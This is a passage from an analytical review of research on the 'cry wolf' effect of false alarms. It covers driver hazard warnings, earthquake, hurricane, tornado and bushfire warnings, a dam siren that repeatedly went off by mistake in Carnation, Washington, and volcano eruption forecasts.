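Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, studied warnings for drivers, who have much less time to think than people bidding for protection. They showed people dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers said whether it was on the left or the right. Three quick beeps helped them, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. When the beeps came half a second before the hazard, drivers located it an average of 77 milliseconds after it began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and hazard started together.

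The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added clips without a hazard and false beeps. In one group 80 percent of the beeps were true, and in the other 50 percent were. The beeps no longer made either group faster or more accurate at detecting hazards.

Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers ignored the warnings once some were false. But if lost credibility were the whole explanation, the more reliable beep should have kept some of its value, because it raised the chance of a hazard from 50 to 80 percent, while the other beep carried no information. The experiments differed in the driver's task as well as in false alarms. When every clip has a hazard, the driver needs a beep only to know when to answer, but when half the clips are safe, the driver must first decide whether there is anything to report. Drivers in the second experiment were also right so often that a warning could do little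 to improve their accuracy.

Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms per session, whatever the percentage. Even their more reliable system produced 20, whereas some driving-simulator studies that reported better results had eight or fewer. They also discuss research finding that "unnecessary" alarms, for which the driver can see a plausible reason, reduce compliance less than false ones. This seems to conflict with Breznitz's finding that explanations failed to restore credibility, but his volunteers had to take the experimenter's word, while a driver who sees a car edge toward the road can judge the reason directly.

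The paper cites *Cry Wolf* for three claims: that false alarms reduce compliance and response rates, that operators tend to ignore a system with too many of them, and that drivers may accept only a certain number before they stop listening. Breznitz's results on protective behavior lend some support to the first claim. The second applies his results to people running machines, although his subjects were people awaiting a shock. The third is about how many false alarms drivers will tolerate, and comparing reactions before and after a cancelled shock cannot show that.

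Manzey and colleagues cite Breznitz's book, alongside experiments on alarm response, as evidence that operators respond slowly to alarms or ignore them. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* cites it for the "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) use "cry-wolf" for falling compliance but credit a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues rather than the book. According to Manzey and colleagues, people in that experiment responded quickly when at least 39 percent of alarms were true and slowly when only 25 percent were.

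The magazine *Nautilus* calls *Cry Wolf* a "foundational text" and says that every false alarm in the shock experiments made alert systems seem less trustworthy. Breznitz inferred that loss of trust from his volunteers' reactions, while LeClerc and Joslyn asked their students to rate their trust in each night's forecast on a six-point scale.

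## Public warnings of storms, earthquakes and fires

People who ignore a true warning at home can die, whereas students who ignore one in a laboratory lose only a few points. People at home can also compare a warning with the sky, the television and what their neighbors are doing. Disaster researchers have looked for the cry-wolf effect in evacuations, surveys and casualty records. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things, and some researchers call the effect a myth.

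### The argument that it is a myth

In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) list the idea that false alarms are a problem among seven popular myths about warnings, though they claim only that false alarms do not always weaken the response to later warnings. If officials order an evacuation and nothing happens, people will keep trusting the system as long as the officials clearly explain the mistake, but people will eventually ignore sirens that keep malfunctioning without explanation. They add that a well-explained false alarm can teach people about the hazard, and that the public prefers officials to err on the side of caution.

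This optimism comes from their view of how people respond. A person has to hear a warning, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them, decide what to do and do it. An earlier false alarm may reduce belief, but belief also depends on how specific the warning is, who issues it and whether the neighbors are leaving. Most people look for confirmation before they act, so a skeptic may still be persuaded.

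Sorensen, another disaster researcher, called the effect a myth in 1993 but wrote only that it does not always reduce response. As Mackie points out, this implies that it sometimes does. A 2002 workshop on hazard warnings also called the effect a myth, then added that rare events produce it.

The sharper disagreement is over explaining false alarms. Mileti and Peek advise it, but explanations did not restore credibility in Breznitz's experiment. They cite *Cry Wolf* for the harm that repeated, unexplained alarms can do, but do not mention this result. They cite a 1987 report by Baker on Hurricanes Elena and Kate for the value of explaining an unnecessary evacuation.

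Breznitz's experiments are only loosely comparable to public warnings. When a hurricane turns away, residents can watch it hit somewhere else, so they get proof of the danger as well as an explanation for the false alarm, whereas Breznitz's volunteers had only the experimenter's word. He also measured fear, while disaster researchers mostly care whether people evacuate, and a family can be less frightened by a second warning and still leave.

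The reason for a false alarm probably matters too. People have good reason to doubt a siren that has malfunctioned, but little reason to doubt a forecast because an earlier storm changed course. Researchers could test this directly by explaining a false alarm to some residents and not to others. The main field studies instead compare people's reactions over time, or between places with different false-alarm ratios.

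### Earthquakes that did not come

In 1976 residents of Los Angeles County heard a series of predictions of a "great and destructive" earthquake. Turner (1983) used the long wait that followed to test several hypotheses, including that people would decide the alarm had been unjustified from the start. Instead, they became less skeptical, so Turner rejected the idea of a cry-wolf effect.

Mackie objects that "crying wolf" should refer to the result of a series of failed warnings, not to a judgment that the first one was baseless. People's sense of urgency declined as they waited, and they thought the earthquake less imminent. Turner interpreted this as growing realism, but it could also have been the start of warning fatigue. Either way, waiting for a disaster is different from learning that it is no longer expected, so the study provides little evidence about Breznitz's effect.

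A closer match was Iben Browning's prediction of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around December 3, 1990. Browning was a business consultant and self-taught climatologist. His prediction had been in the news since late 1989, but it took until October 1990 for an expert group to announce that it had no scientific value. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, and no earthquake came.

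Atwood and Major (1998) questioned a panel of residents about the episode. The main result, reproduced in *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006), was that after the date passed, 46.7 percent said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction and 16.7 percent said they would pay more. According to Mackie, people also spent less time thinking about and preparing for an earthquake than they had before.

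As in the shock experiments, people feared a threat with a known date, and then it did not happen. But anyone might stop preparing once the date had passed, whether or not they would believe a new warning. The answers about future predictions are more relevant, though they describe only intentions. They also concern predictions in general, whereas people who knew that seismologists had dismissed Browning could sensibly ignore the next such forecaster and still trust an official warning. Major and Atwood report in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen* that some people found the news messages more credible afterwards and others found them less credible.

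### Hurricanes Bertha and Fran

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina. Dow (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, describes a study with Cutter in which interviewers questioned 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at store entrances, less than two weeks after Fran. Forty-two percent had evacuated for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran.

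The increase does not rule out a cry-wolf effect, because Fran was the stronger storm and even more people might have evacuated if Bertha had never happened. A better clue is that few people changed their behavior in the direction Breznitz would predict. Seventy-six percent did the same thing both times. If all these percentages describe the same people, about 21 percent stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, and only about 3 percent did the reverse. More than nine in ten of those who left unnecessarily for Bertha would then have left again for Fran.

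This is consistent with Baker's 1991 review of surveys taken after at least twelve hurricanes. According to Mileti and colleagues' summary of the review, most residents who had evacuated unnecessarily would leave again when another storm threatened.

Dow also asked residents what they would do if another hurricane approached. About a third would leave, 21 percent would not, and 48 percent said it would depend, mainly on the storm. Only a few of those who would stay blamed false alarms, and 81 percent of them had stayed for both Bertha and Fran. Most thought their homes were safe.

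Dow and Cutter reasoned that if crying wolf were a major problem, people would have rated their sources of information as less reliable for Hurricane Fran than for Hurricane Bertha. They found no such drop. Mackie objects that nobody had measured reliability before the hurricanes, so there was no baseline. The same objection applies to Dow's less reassuring conclusion that government officials suffered a significant loss of credibility. Residents rated officials as less reliable than the Weather Channel, a television network, but without a baseline it is hard to know whether the false alarms caused this or whether residents had always preferred the Weather Channel.

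### Tornadoes and the false-alarm ratio

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and this false-alarm ratio varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to analyze tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

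They also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If so, people's weaker response to warnings roughly cancels the benefit of a more sensitive alarm.

However, casualty records cannot show why people died. In theory, residents of places with many false alarms take shelter more slowly, but nobody observed them doing so. Forecasters may also issue more false alarms where tornadoes are hard to detect, and residents may find those tornadoes harder to see coming. A regression can adjust for this difficulty only if somebody has measured it.

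For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues conducted 804 telephone interviews after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, starting soon enough that people could still remember what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's actual false-alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, but the actual ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were.

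This fits poorly with Breznitz's theory, in which people lose faith in warnings because they notice the failures. Residents may grow skeptical without being able to say how often warnings fail, or the counties may have differed in some other way that affected behavior. With only 17 events, the analysis had at most 17 different county ratios, regardless of how many people were interviewed. The response rate was only 11 percent, and 31 percent of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13 percent of the counties' residents.

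People do not agree on what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35 percent described a warning issued without good cause, including mistaken sightings and lies, and 8.5 percent did not know. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect, but it does not announce afterwards that a warning was false.

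Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found an even wider gap between actual and perceived false alarms in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents estimated that 39 percent of local tornado warnings were false, while the actual average for their counties was about 87 percent. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning was false. The perceived and actual ratios were almost uncorrelated.

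Students in the road-salting experiment reacted to a difference of only four percentage points, but they saw dozens of forecasts in one session. Residents may wait months between tornado warnings, and a violent thunderstorm may convince them that a warning was right even if no tornado formed.

Lim and colleagues found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people had taken protective action. Contrary to the cry-wolf effect, people who estimated a higher false-alarm ratio were more likely to have acted, with the odds rising about 8 percent for every ten-point increase in the estimate. People who considered alerts more accurate were also more likely to have acted.

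Someone who takes shelter at every warning has more reason to remember the ones that came to nothing. Caution may therefore lead people to believe there are more false alarms, so the result does not show that this belief makes people careful. The perceived false-alarm ratio was almost unrelated to perceived accuracy, although a warning system with more false alarms is by definition less accurate. Some respondents may have understood the question differently from the researchers.

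Whitmer, Schroeder and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk*, also found signs that people who had experienced false alarms of weather emergencies considered such emergencies more dangerous and wanted to be warned of them. Again, the false alarms may not be the cause, because people who live where a hazard is common hear more false alarms and also have more reason to fear the hazard.

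When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would change people's reactions, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55 percent said they would be more likely to look for more information before deciding whether to act, and 44 percent said they would be more critical. Disaster researchers expect people to look for information, and doing so may be harmless two days before a hurricane. After a tornado warning, though, the Weather Service advises most people to shelter immediately, so even people willing to follow directions could lose valuable minutes by looking for information first.

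People in the surveys reported much more relief after a false alarm than during the warning (up 1.6 points on a five-point scale) and more gratitude (up 1.4). Embarrassment rose by only 0.1, which gives little support to the idea that false alarms make people feel foolish. People who board up a house or leave town while the neighbors watch may feel more embarrassed.

### Warning fatigue in bushfire country

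An area's false-alarm ratio does not show how many warnings people have heard. If no warnings were true, the ratio is 100 percent whether there was one false warning or thirty. A single false alarm before a hurricane may do little harm even if years of warnings wear people out.

Mackie argues that disaster researchers dismissed warning fatigue as a myth too quickly because they had mostly studied hazards that arrive soon after the warning. Australian officials, by contrast, warn of bushfires months ahead, year after year. In Mackie's thesis, the public thinks the authorities are crying wolf when threats repeatedly fail to arrive, and warning fatigue is the cumulative result. False alarms are only one part of warning fatigue. Of the 1,234 fire-weather warnings the Australian weather bureau issued in the 2002–2003 fire season, 40 percent were false alarms, but residents could also tire of the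 rest.

After two rounds of interviews, Mackie developed a questionnaire that measured five components of fatigue: trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, skepticism and helplessness. Residents of fire-prone areas in three states answered it during the fire season that ran from November 2011 to April 2012. Fatigue declined as the season went on, whereas it should have grown if official warnings caused it. Mackie thinks media stories over the winter had tired people of the subject before the official warnings began.

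That is plausible, but the survey began only after the winter. People may also take warnings more seriously when fires are possible. The questionnaire is better evidence that people can feel tired of warnings than that this fatigue stops them from leaving when a fire comes.

Peter Sandman, the risk communication specialist, told Mackie that warning fatigue is real but that people often overstate its risks. He thinks warnings lose more credibility by exaggerating how likely a disaster is than by exaggerating how bad it could be. The point about likelihood fits Breznitz's finding that cancelling a more probable threat produced a larger false alarm effect.

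### Eight false alarms in Carnation

Carnation, Washington, is a farming town of about 2,000 people downstream from a 200-foot dam owned by Seattle. Its warning siren sounds as a test every Wednesday at noon. On a Tuesday in July 2020, it sounded for more than 40 minutes while a recorded message said the dam had failed. Traffic jammed the roads out of town. According to Nautilus, a crew working on the system had set it off by accident, and seven more false alarms followed over the next four years.

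The mayor, Jim Ribail, drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else was coming. Collienne Becker, who had expected to die during the first alarm, told the magazine that another would probably still make her panic, but that she would wait to find out if it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. But the director of the local senior center said the alarms had left the center better prepared.

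Breznitz's volunteers became less afraid as well as less inclined to protect themselves, while Becker expects to be just as frightened but slower to leave. The sound of the siren has itself become distressing in Carnation, and Becker now leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the test. Heart rate would therefore be a poor measure of lost credibility there.

The town also shows the limits of explaining a false alarm. Residents learned that workers had caused the first one, and Seattle's utility later admitted failing them and replaced the system. The new sirens were too quiet at first, and then the system produced the eighth false alarm. Honestly telling people that equipment is faulty gives them no reason to trust it until it is fixed. One town's experience cannot show how common this reaction is, but it fits the exception Mileti and Peek made for sirens that keep malfunctioning.

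### Later uses of the idea

Disaster researchers often cite *Cry Wolf* for the general idea of the false alarm effect and seldom for its experiments. Dow cites it for the phrase "crying wolf syndrome". Trainor and colleagues cite it when describing weather professionals' belief that too many warnings make the public complacent. They also list Atwood and Major among researchers who found that false alarms have little impact, although the abstract of Atwood and Major's study reports a false alarm effect.

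The book's ideas are also cited secondhand. Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* cites Breznitz on feeling foolish only as quoted in Mackie's own thesis. Mackie also writes in the note that after enough false alarms people may reinterpret later warnings as benign. The thesis credits this idea to Breznitz, but the note credits it to the tornado studies by Trainor and colleagues and by Simmons and Sutter.

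*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, August 2026) does not cite Breznitz. It credits the "crying wolf" hypothesis to Dow and Cutter, who had tested it and found only a minor effect. Ardid and colleagues apply the cost-loss rule to machine-learning forecasts for five volcanoes, including Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. They estimate that closing Ontake costs $1 million a day and that missing the eruption cost $400 million. With 40 false alarms and no missed eruption, closures would have cost $40 million and saved 90 percent of the loss.

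This calculation assumes that people act on every alert. If closures prevented only a fraction *c* of the loss, the net saving would be $400 million × *c* minus $40 million, so the forecasts would still be worthwhile even if poor compliance reduced *c* to just above 10 percent. Officials can also close a trail whether or not hikers believe the forecast.

Ardid and colleagues nevertheless take the loss of trust seriously. They suggest keeping an alert in place until the risk has stayed low for several days, so that it does not switch on and off. At Whakaari in New Zealand, this would have meant alerts on 118 of 1,645 days. They also propose presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, instead of as predictions of an eruption.

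Such an alert could still be correct if the volcano did not erupt, which might protect the credibility of the people who issue it. But Australia already has fire-danger ratings, and Mackie still heard from residents there who were tired of warnings.
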